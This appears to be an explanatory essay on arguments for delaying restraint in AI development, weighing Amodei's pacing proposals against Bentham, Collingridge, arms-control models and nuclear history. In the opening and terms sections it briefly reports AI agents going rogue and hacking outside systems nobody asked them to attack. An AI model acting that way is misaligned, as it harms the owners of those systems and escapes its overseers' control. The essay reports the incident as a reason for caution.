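# The argument that restraint in AI development must wait for a better time

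## What does it mean to say that the time is not right for restraint?

Many people who build or govern artificial intelligence (AI) accept that its development may need limits but disagree about when the limits should begin. A common answer is "not yet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" when people floated the idea in 2023, but that companies must now improve their models more slowly. The models of 2023 were too weak to act on their own or to deceive anyone to much effect, so a pause would have given researchers more time but little to study. By the summer of 2026, AI models were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

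The change may be good judgement, since the facts had changed and a person who wanted a limit only when it would do some good would have changed position too. It may also show that arguments about timing depend on who is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A company has a reason to put off restraint while it trails, and may find restraint convenient once it leads. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether such a change reflects good judgement or self-interest.

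### Terms

Restraint means deliberately not building, testing or deploying something one could, or doing so more slowly, so it covers more than bans. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, included slowing research in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety.

A pause completely stops some kind of AI development, for a set time or until a condition is met. It can be narrow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped only some of its training after AI agents went rogue and hacked outside systems. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. A moratorium is a temporary halt, agreed or ordered, and can apply to any technology.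 Grace gives the example of early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), who organised their own moratorium and then wrote guidelines.

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors already have at the banks they oversee.

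Verification matters because rivals who would both gain from a limit may still fail to adopt it. Suppose two companies would both be better off if both slowed down. Racing wins a company customers if its rival slows down, and keeps it from losing them if its rival races. So both race, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma. In a milder case, each company would rather slow down with its rival than beat it, and races only because it might otherwise slow down alone. The classicist F. M. Cornford described this problem among academics in *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a satirical guide to university politics. He wrote that most people would rather behave honestly but don't because they fear that everybody else will cheat. A prisoner's dilemma calls for some penalty on cheating, but in the milder case it may be enough for each side to see what the other is doing.

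### The objection and its five versions

The timing objection is the claim that a limit may be right in principle but that nobody should adopt it yet. In its general form, limit L is acceptable only once condition C holds. A person who makes the objection has conceded the principle, so the dispute moves from L to C. Both sincere supporters of the limit and people who quietly oppose it can make this objection. To justify waiting, they must show that C is absent and also that either L without C is worse than no limit at all or waiting brings some gain that outweighs what may go wrong in the meantime.

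Sometimes the missing condition, C, is proof of the danger. Amodei's judgment about 2023 is close to this, because it rests on what that year's models could not do.

In another version of the argument, a developer a year behind its rival can say that a freeze today would make its inferiority permanent, and that it will gladly discuss limits once it has caught up. The leader worries that a limit would erase its lead. In a second essay, in November 2026, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Unless a race is tied, some developers are ahead and others are behind, so on almost any date either side can use its position as a reason to postpone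 restraint.

Other people would accept a limit if anyone could check that it was being followed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress across the industry. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown.

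The last version of the argument is that nobody should go first. The same signatories described the pressure behind it, writing that intense competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Anthropic reasoned similarly in a 2026 report that proposed a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading laboratories. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

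### An old argument

Arguments of this kind are older than AI. In 1809 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham started to collect the bad arguments that politicians used to block reform, many of them from debates in Parliament. Peter Singer (2015) recounts that one target was the defence of "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a landowner could in effect choose the member. A friend edited the collection from Bentham's unfinished papers, and it was published in English as *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). One whole part of the book covers arguments for delay.

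The "Procrastinator's Argument" runs, "Wait a little, this is not the time." Bentham used the name for any claim that a proposal is premature when the speaker offers no proof, such as showing that necessary information is missing or that some preparatory step would be convenient. He thought people who talk this way oppose the measure but are afraid or ashamed to show it, so "the objection exists in the will, not in the judgment, of the objector." He compared the argument to a plea in abatement, a lawyer's device for getting rid of a case on a technical point without addressing its merits, which a dishonest defendant uses to wear the other side out. Bentham held that the proper day to remove a nuisance is the first day anyone proposes it, and that whoever opposes removing it that day will, if he dares, oppose it on every other.

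Bentham did accept that a supporter of a measure might honestly call it premature. The public might feel an evil without yet understanding its cause, and so distrust the remedy. Bentham called waiting in such a case "an expedient of unhappily necessary prudence".

The next chapter, on the "Snail's-pace Argument", is more relevant to pacing AI development than to pausing it. It criticizes politicians who praise gradual reform as a way to leave most of the work undone. Bentham imagined a man who keeps six racehorses but cannot afford even one. A gradualist friend advises him to spend the first year deciding which horse to sell, sell it in the second, and then think no more about it.

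Sydney Smith, a clergyman and wit who reviewed the book, described a different kind of procrastinator in *Fallacies Of Anti-Reformers*. These feeble friends of improvement are sincerely waiting for "an imaginary period" of peace and goodwill in which even the oppressor will be glad to stop, but that period never arrives.

Cornford's version appeared in 1908, in a chapter that begins from the premise that there is only one argument for doing something and that the rest are arguments for doing nothing. One of these is the Principle of Unripe Time, which holds that people should not do now what they now think right, because the moment at which they think it right has not yet come. Cornford meant the contradiction as a joke, but did not think the people who used the principle were frauds. In Cornford's account, real dishonesty is rare, and the motive in academic politics is fear, often of nothing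 worse than what a senior colleague will say. Cornford also compared time to the medlar, a fruit that people eat only after it has softened. Like the medlar, time "has a trick of going rotten before it is ripe", so a person who waits for the perfect moment may miss a usable one.

Bentham blamed concealed hostility and Cornford blamed timidity, so both criticized the speaker's motives, which is a weak way to answer an argument. Bentham knew this. An earlier chapter of the same book lists the "imputation of bad motive" as a fallacy, on the ground that motives are hidden and that a good measure is no worse for its author's motives. The same reasoning applies to a person who says "wait", who may be selfish and still be right about the timing.

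### When waiting is reasonable

Bentham also assumes too much with his example of a nuisance, since removing a nuisance does good at any time. A limit on AI does harm too, some of it serious. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and more people will die if a slowdown delays such cures. Whether the limit does enough good to justify this harm can depend on when it starts.

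Waiting is rational when information is coming. Suppose evaluators will know in three months whether a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the result could change the decision, if it will arrive before the model can do harm, and if nobody takes an irreversible step in the meantime, a decision in three months will be better than a guess today. If any of these conditions fails, most of the case for waiting fails too. The inquiry must also be honest. The legal site Lawfare cites Amodei's requirement that the search for evidence of danger be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Likewise, people who say they are waiting for proof of danger should be able to describe what would persuade them. If they will accept only the disaster itself as proof, they are taking the position that Smith, following Bentham, mocked, of building no parapets on a bridge until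 enough people have fallen off.

A rule can also come too early to fit the technology it governs. Lawfare observes that many state and federal bills in the United States treat AI as one fixed technology, and that their definitions may not fit the next generation of models. Grace, who favours taking a slowdown seriously, lists a similar worry among the usual objections, which is that regulators cannot know much about advanced AI, partly because it does not exist yet. This is a good reason to write rules that a regulator can amend, but a weaker reason to write none, because legislatures are slow and a government that waits for AI to stop changing may never start drafting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes legislatures as slow and notes that AI models, which could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, now write most of the code at the big AI companies.

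The worry about acting alone has the most force. If only the careful slow down, the careless will build the most powerful systems and decide how to use them. Even people who want a pause give this some weight. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing to China. The worry supports a joint limit, and it gives no reason to put off arranging one.

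### Four questions for any timing objection

Since we can't see people's motives, it is more useful to question the objection than the person making it. The first thing to check is whether the speaker has named the condition they are waiting for. Someone who says only "when the time is right" has not. If they say "when models can carry out cyberattacks without help", other people can dispute whether that is the right thing to wait for. A condition stated in advance also counts for more than one described afterwards, because nobody can tailor it to events that have not happened. Amodei described his afterwards, explaining in 2026 what had been missing in 2023.

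Conditions for restraint differ in whether anyone could observe that they had been met. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but no observation will settle whether a rival "can be trusted". Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is definite, but it depends on a belief inside one company, and outsiders would learn that it had been met only if Anthropic told them.

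Waiting can make the condition for restraint more or less likely to be met. Verification will get easier only if somebody uses the time to build the tools, as *Pacing the Frontier* calls for. Waiting for a safer lead can be self-defeating, because a rival who sees the gap widen has more reason to hurry. Lifland doubts that the American lead over China could ever be enough on its own, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the lead is far shorter than that.

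The last question is whether the speaker acted when the condition arrived. By Amodei's account it had arrived by September 2026, and Anthropic did act. It committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In November it added, as an experiment, a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland calls this "non-negligible" and estimates that, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's first essay to proposing to slow a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and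 after reading the second he changed the 50 to 85. For legislation, the second essay suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

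## Why can every moment look like a bad one for restraint?

Someone can sincerely set a fair condition for restraint and still wait a very long time for it to be met. A limit is easiest to adopt when the harm is clear, the technology is still easy to change, rivals are on decent terms and nobody is badly behind. These conditions tend to occur at different times, and some make others less likely. Scholars of technology and of arms control have described parts of this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their accounts do not depend on anyone being dishonest.

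### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a harm, people must know that a technology will cause it and still be able to alter the technology. Early on they don't know what to alter, and by the time they do, they can do little about it.

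Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today the harms are plain, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

He also described other obstacles, which later writers have tended to neglect, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. One is competition between firms or countries. When everybody expects the future to be built around one technology, rivals compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. Another is scale. Projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are expensive to reverse. Collingridge's examples included nuclear power and the American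 space shuttle. Large AI data centres fit the description well, so building them quickly also makes it more expensive, sooner, to change course.

Under the dilemma, people have a respectable reason to refuse a limit in each period. At first they can say that they do not know enough, and later that too much depends on the technology. A person could sincerely hold the first view and then the second without a limit ever seeming right. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes nuclear weapons this way: leaders disagreed about the threat when the weapons were new, and by the time most people recognised it, countries had built their security around them.

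Societies do sometimes control technologies in time, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, would mean that they never do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Regulators often lagged, for example by letting millions of dirty cars onto the road, but they eventually caught up. It helped that they usually understood the harm from new machines, because a new engine still emits familiar pollutants. They understood the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power less well, but a few competent organisations ran those systems, and almost everyone agreed that an accident would be terrible.

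Regulators did worse when the harm came from an unknown mechanism, such as the way chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, or when it depended on how people chose to use a product. They also struggled with technologies that are hard to define, among which the article includes AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers many different activities, so a rule that applies to everything under the name can easily restrict the wrong ones. Frontier AI seems to be a mixed case. A few companies train the most capable models in a few very large facilities, which resembles nuclear power, but people use the models for almost anything. This suggests that training is easier to limit than use. The article also warns that regulating late works only where nature can tolerate the early damage long enough for regulators to catch up. Anyone who proposes to regulate AI the way governments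 regulated car exhaust is assuming that early mistakes with AI will be as reversible as smog.

### Gray's paradox

Good evidence and an adaptable technology are not enough for restraint if the parties who must agree are enemies. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that enemies cannot agree on anything that matters. Countries arm because they are hostile, and the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). In his view, once relations improve enough for a treaty, the treaty no longer matters much, so arms control is "either impossible or unimportant".

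Gray drew on the conferences of the 1920s and 1930s and on the American-Soviet talks about long-range nuclear weapons. Payne adds the testimony of Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". Brown also thought that the success of arms control depended largely on relations between the two governments, and that arms control did much less to change those relations.

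Gray's followers apply the argument to the present. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France, and argues that Russia and China want to overturn the order that American negotiators hope to stabilise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Payne co-founded, restated the case in August and added that a government anxious to protect an agreement will be slow to challenge violations of it.

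Gray thought these agreements were futile at any time, so he was not objecting to their timing. But anyone who says that limits must wait for better relations accepts half of his argument. If Gray was right, relations will improve enough for limits only when the limits are no longer needed.

Gray cannot have been wholly right, because some rivals did agree. The United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Trachtenberg replies that American officials had expected the 1972 treaty on missile defence to discourage the Soviet build-up of missiles able to strike American forces, but the greatest build-up came after it. This is a fair point about one treaty, but as a general defence of Gray it risks being circular, since a critic can call any agreement unimportant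 once rivals have signed it.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) offers a more direct test by comparing the superpowers with Britain and France during their nineteenth-century naval rivalry. The superpowers negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades, while Britain and France never negotiated over warships, although it is hard to argue that they were the more hostile pair. Only one of three possible explanations accounted for much of the difference: the superpowers tied their arms race to the rest of their diplomacy, while the naval race ran largely apart from Anglo-French relations. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but these suggest that politics matters, as Gray said. They do not suggest that hostile politics rules out agreement.

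Restraint may also improve relations. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that restraint and better relations reinforce each other, and cites a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and better offensive weapons, that Kosygin would then feel compelled to do the same, and that both would bear "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The letter started the process that led to the arms agreements of 1972. Johnson's reasoning did not require the two governments to trust or like each other. States may even sign arms agreements in order to compete. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have usually pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the treaty on missile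 defence.

### Leaders and followers

Two rivals may both want a limit but never at the same time, because each wants to fix the balance when it is favorable to itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States proposed that both superpowers scrap their obsolete bombers. It had more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union and would have destroyed more, but *To Arms Control or Not* observes that the deal would have increased its relative advantage. Britain's old naval standard, which required a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined, left even less room for compromise because no rival could meet the same standard while Britain did.

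A balance that suits both sides when they sign a treaty may not last. Perkovich notes that if it later shifts, the disadvantaged side will become interested in cheating or withdrawing, and suggests that Russia may have come to think the balance under the 1987 missile treaty had shifted against it.

Bargaining adds to the delay. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) explains that each side wants the best possible terms and fears that the other will take eagerness as willingness to make concessions. A Russian official who wanted nuclear talks, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to withhold them as leverage over Ukraine. And as long as nothing has gone badly wrong, having no agreement seems to do little harm.

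Rivals can both want a limit when they expect further racing to change nothing. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in the talks that produced the 1972 agreements, wrote that the most likely outcome of the technology race was stalemate. Rivals might also be willing to agree very early, before either knows who will lead. But on Collingridge's account, they know least about the danger then, so they would have the most trouble saying what the limit should cover.

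### A model of cheating and inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more exact explanation of why some hostile rivals reach agreements and most do not. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Rivals could save much of this money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have led to anyway. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for their failure to do so, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove it is complying by giving its rival enough access. They therefore try to explain why states so often refuse that access.

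In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. An investment may fail, but the state can try again. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, and the newly armed state can demand more.

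Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out and invests. With a deal, it promises not to arm and receives better offers in return. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.2 |
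| τ | The chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be calculated |
| k | The cost of one period of arming | 0.1 |
| S | The surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons | See next row |
| V | What it can expect if its rival catches it and the deal ends | W − V is 2, then 3 |

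The right side is the temptation to cheat. Cheating costs k now and, with probability λ, brings a gain of W − V in the next period. The left side is the deterrent. The monitoring state can reward compliance with at most the surplus S, and it can withdraw that reward only if it discovers the cheating. It does so if the arming succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the arming fails and its intelligence services notice, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

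The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe a real rivalry. The states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, so when δ is 0.9 the total they could ever divide is worth 10, and a surplus of 1 means that having no deal would waste a tenth of that total. The left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ. If W − V is 2, the right side is 0.26, so τ must be at least about 0.11, which means catching one failed attempt in nine. If W − V is 3, the right side is 0.44, and τ must be at least about 0.36. The necessary chance of detection therefore more than triples when the gain from cheating grows by half.

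Secret arming that succeeds sooner has a similar effect. If λ doubles to 0.4 while W − V stays at 2, τ must be about 0.48.

A deal needs closer monitoring when the winner of a secret race stands to gain more, so monitoring that would have been enough last year may be too weak now. This is a problem for people who want to wait for proof of danger, because proof that a technology is dangerous is often also proof that it is powerful. The evidence that persuades people to accept a limit may also make breaking it more attractive.

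Rising stakes can also make agreement easier. Suppose W − V is 3 but an arms race would now waste twice as much, so that S is 2. Then τ need only be about 0.06. People who expect the most capable AI to give its owner a decisive advantage are describing a rise in W − V, which makes agreement harder, while those who expect the race to end badly for everyone are describing a rise in S, which makes it easier. Rivals who come to believe the race will end badly for everyone may find a deal possible with the monitoring they already have.

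If intelligence services cannot detect enough, the arming state can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But a team that checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An arming state that expects this will refuse inspections.

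A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes unsafe. If the arming state in the example above could safely allow a detection rate of up to 0.3, a deal would be possible when W − V was 2 but not when it was 3. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

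Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and asked for more access.

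Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, starting with the Washington Naval Treaty, but reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so nobody needed inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on aircraft and armies would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused such inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed the shortage, France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

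Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons during the Cold War. Negotiations over a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the 1972 agreements because by then each side could watch the other's missiles by satellite. The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty were small and mobile, which made satellites inadequate. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

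The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races in which the problem appeared, not how much arming the problem caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves and do not rule out other causes. A follower of Gray would point out that by 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations were improving. The contrast between 1964 and 1972 is stronger evidence, because the rivals were the same, the limits were similar and, in their account, the main change was in what each side could see.

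It also gives the timing objection some support, since a person who said in 1964 that limits on missiles must wait for better monitoring would have been right. But the delay ended because governments built satellites. Coe and Vaynman mention other things that could help, including a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, although each side would have to believe the other had not infiltrated the inspectorate.

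Some technologies are much harder to monitor than missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors must see so much to detect cheating that they also learn many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons. AI models seem to belong there too, since the same model can write business software or attack a power grid. But the data centres that train them are large and comparatively few, so rivals may find it easier to agree on limits to compute than on limits to how finished models are used.

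Amy J. Nelson points out that uncertainty about new technology makes agreements both more necessary and harder to reach. Vaynman and Volpe note that states can handle some of this uncertainty with flexible provisions, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason to delay an agreement.

### What repeated delay costs

All these mechanisms produce delays that look reasonable one at a time. Suppose that, without a limit, some disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year. This figure is only an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI. Someone who waits because they expect calmer conditions in two years accepts a risk of about 6% (1 − 0.97²). If calmer conditions take ten years to arrive, the risk is about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

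The people in this story accept a 6% risk five times, for a combined risk of 26% that nobody ever decides to accept. The fifth argument for waiting may be just as good as the first. Their mistake is in the forecast, because each time they compare the limit with a two-year wait instead of with the time such waits usually take. Someone whose date for better conditions has already slipped twice has some evidence of how long that is, and should use it.

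The calculation overstates the benefit of restraint, because few limits would remove a danger completely. If the limit only cut the yearly risk from 3% to 2%, adopting it at once would still leave a risk of about 18% over the ten years, so the delay would add about eight percentage points. Whether avoiding that added risk is worth losing ten years of benefits depends on what the benefits are.

### When waiting is worth the risk

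Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives, and it can justify delay. Suppose a technology has an even chance of doing 10 units of harm. A limit would prevent the harm but lose 4 units of benefits whether or not the danger is real. Adopting the limit today means a loss of 4, and never adopting it means an average loss of 5. If a test next year will settle the question, and nothing can go wrong before then, it is better to wait, because half the time the test will show that no limit is necessary, and the average loss falls to 2.

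These numbers are also invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. Suppose a real danger has a two-in-three chance of doing its harm during the year of waiting, after which a limit would be pointless. The average cost of waiting then rises to 4, and the advantage of waiting disappears. It also disappears if the technology becomes entrenched, so that a limit costs 8 next year instead of 4. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore closely connected to option value, because the option to impose a limit later loses value as the limit becomes more expensive.

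Collingridge himself recommended keeping options open. He argued that because people cannot predict what a new technology will do, they should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy raises good objections. Flexibility costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so "keep your options open" is empty advice unless people can predict which options they will want. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to give up flexibility for speed.

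The same objections apply to postponing a limit on AI to keep options open. Waiting keeps a later limit possible but may rule out an early one. A pause keeps it possible to build later, but a company that pauses may lose its lead, and patients may die before a treatment arrives. A temporary limit with a review date is easier to correct than a permanent ban, and probably easier than several years of building data centres. Croy's answer to Collingridge is that many technologies, perhaps most, are neither wholly unpredictable nor wholly entrenched. People can foresee some harms while they can still change course, and they can justify slower development where they can already predict the dangers of failure.

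## What happened when nuclear restraint was told to wait?

American governments rejected or postponed limits on nuclear weapons several times between 1946 and 1983, often because the moment seemed wrong. Historians can compare what officials expected from delay with what followed. They also know far more than those officials did about Soviet plans, which matters because American delay cannot have prevented a limit that Moscow would have refused at any date.

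### The Baruch Plan

Officials favoured building first and negotiating later even before anyone had used an atomic bomb. On 31 May 1945 James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told an advisory committee that the United States should push ahead as fast as possible with nuclear research and production while making every effort to improve relations with Russia. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb decision, quotes minutes recording that everyone present broadly agreed. That October the physicist Edward Teller presented research as preparation for a limit, writing to his colleague Enrico Fermi that scientists could only delay a hydrogen bomb, and that international control might have "a more stable basis" once people knew the full extent of the problem.

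In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the first formal proposal, an American plan, to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would work out inspection afterwards.

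Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have given up its arsenal with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building one. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans kept their bombs, with no fixed date for giving them up. According to History News Network, the American government campaigned for international control on the premise of an implicit American monopoly.

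The negotiations stalled at the end of 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, which explain the failure in different ways. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Meanwhile both countries continued their weapons work, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

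A better-timed American offer probably would not have changed this. Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of the Soviet project in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway describes it as a crash programme from then on. In January 1946, almost five months before Baruch spoke, Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper ways, according to Kurchatov's notes, which came out of Russian archives after the Cold War. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and a plan that put off American disarmament gave him an easy reason to refuse.

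According to a review in The New York Review of Books, nobody seriously considered a deal that would have let the Soviet Union build bombs but limited how many each side could have and how they could be used. Such a deal might have required less of Stalin than a ban. There is strong evidence from Moscow that a ban was unachievable in 1946, but weaker evidence that a limit was also unachievable.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

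The Soviet test started a secret argument in Washington about a far more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb or "the Super", uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and adding fuel makes it more powerful. Its designers expected it to be about a thousand times as strong as the Hiroshima bomb. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, called for a "quantum jump", with money and talent comparable to those of the wartime project.

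At the end of that month, eight members of the commission's General Advisory Committee, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, spent a weekend on the question. All eight hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. Fermi and another physicist, I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to proceed. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

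These advisers had not always opposed the bomb. Galison and Bernstein point out that Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on it, with some doubts, from early 1947 until September 1949, and that Fermi had urged work on it until October. The circumstances had changed because the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb and Strauss's side wanted a crash programme.

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in May 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that American restraint alone would not stop anyone else. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, asked Oppenheimer and Conant why they thought the Soviet Union might follow an American example. According to Bundy, neither ever gave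 a solid reason.

Acheson decided that the country must at least find out whether the bomb was feasible. An early draft of the recommendation to Truman explicitly left the decision about development until later, but Acheson removed that paragraph to satisfy the defence secretary. He also recognised that if the work succeeded, the government would probably start making weapons promptly. Finding out whether the bomb was feasible would therefore make it much harder to stop.

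Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to one second-hand account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly from the options he had, but that somebody should have offered him a better one. Instead of making a unilateral promise or entering an all-out race, the United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device. Both could have continued theoretical work without inspectors in each other's territory, because the instruments that had detected the first Soviet atomic test could detect a larger one. Fermi and Rabi had already more or less suggested this. But the committee had accepted strict secrecy and did not lobby, and nobody seems to have asked either man to elaborate.

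The Baruch Plan also made it difficult to propose a limit that needed no inspection, because Washington had spent three years insisting that inspection must come first. That autumn, Oppenheimer warned a State Department colleague that any proposal less binding than the 1946 plan would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time.

The risk of delay was smaller than Strauss feared. He believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test before starting, it might never have caught up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later compared the American and Soviet programmes test by test. He concluded that even after waiting, the Americans could have matched the Soviet weapons in good time, protected meanwhile by a much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but doubted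 that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

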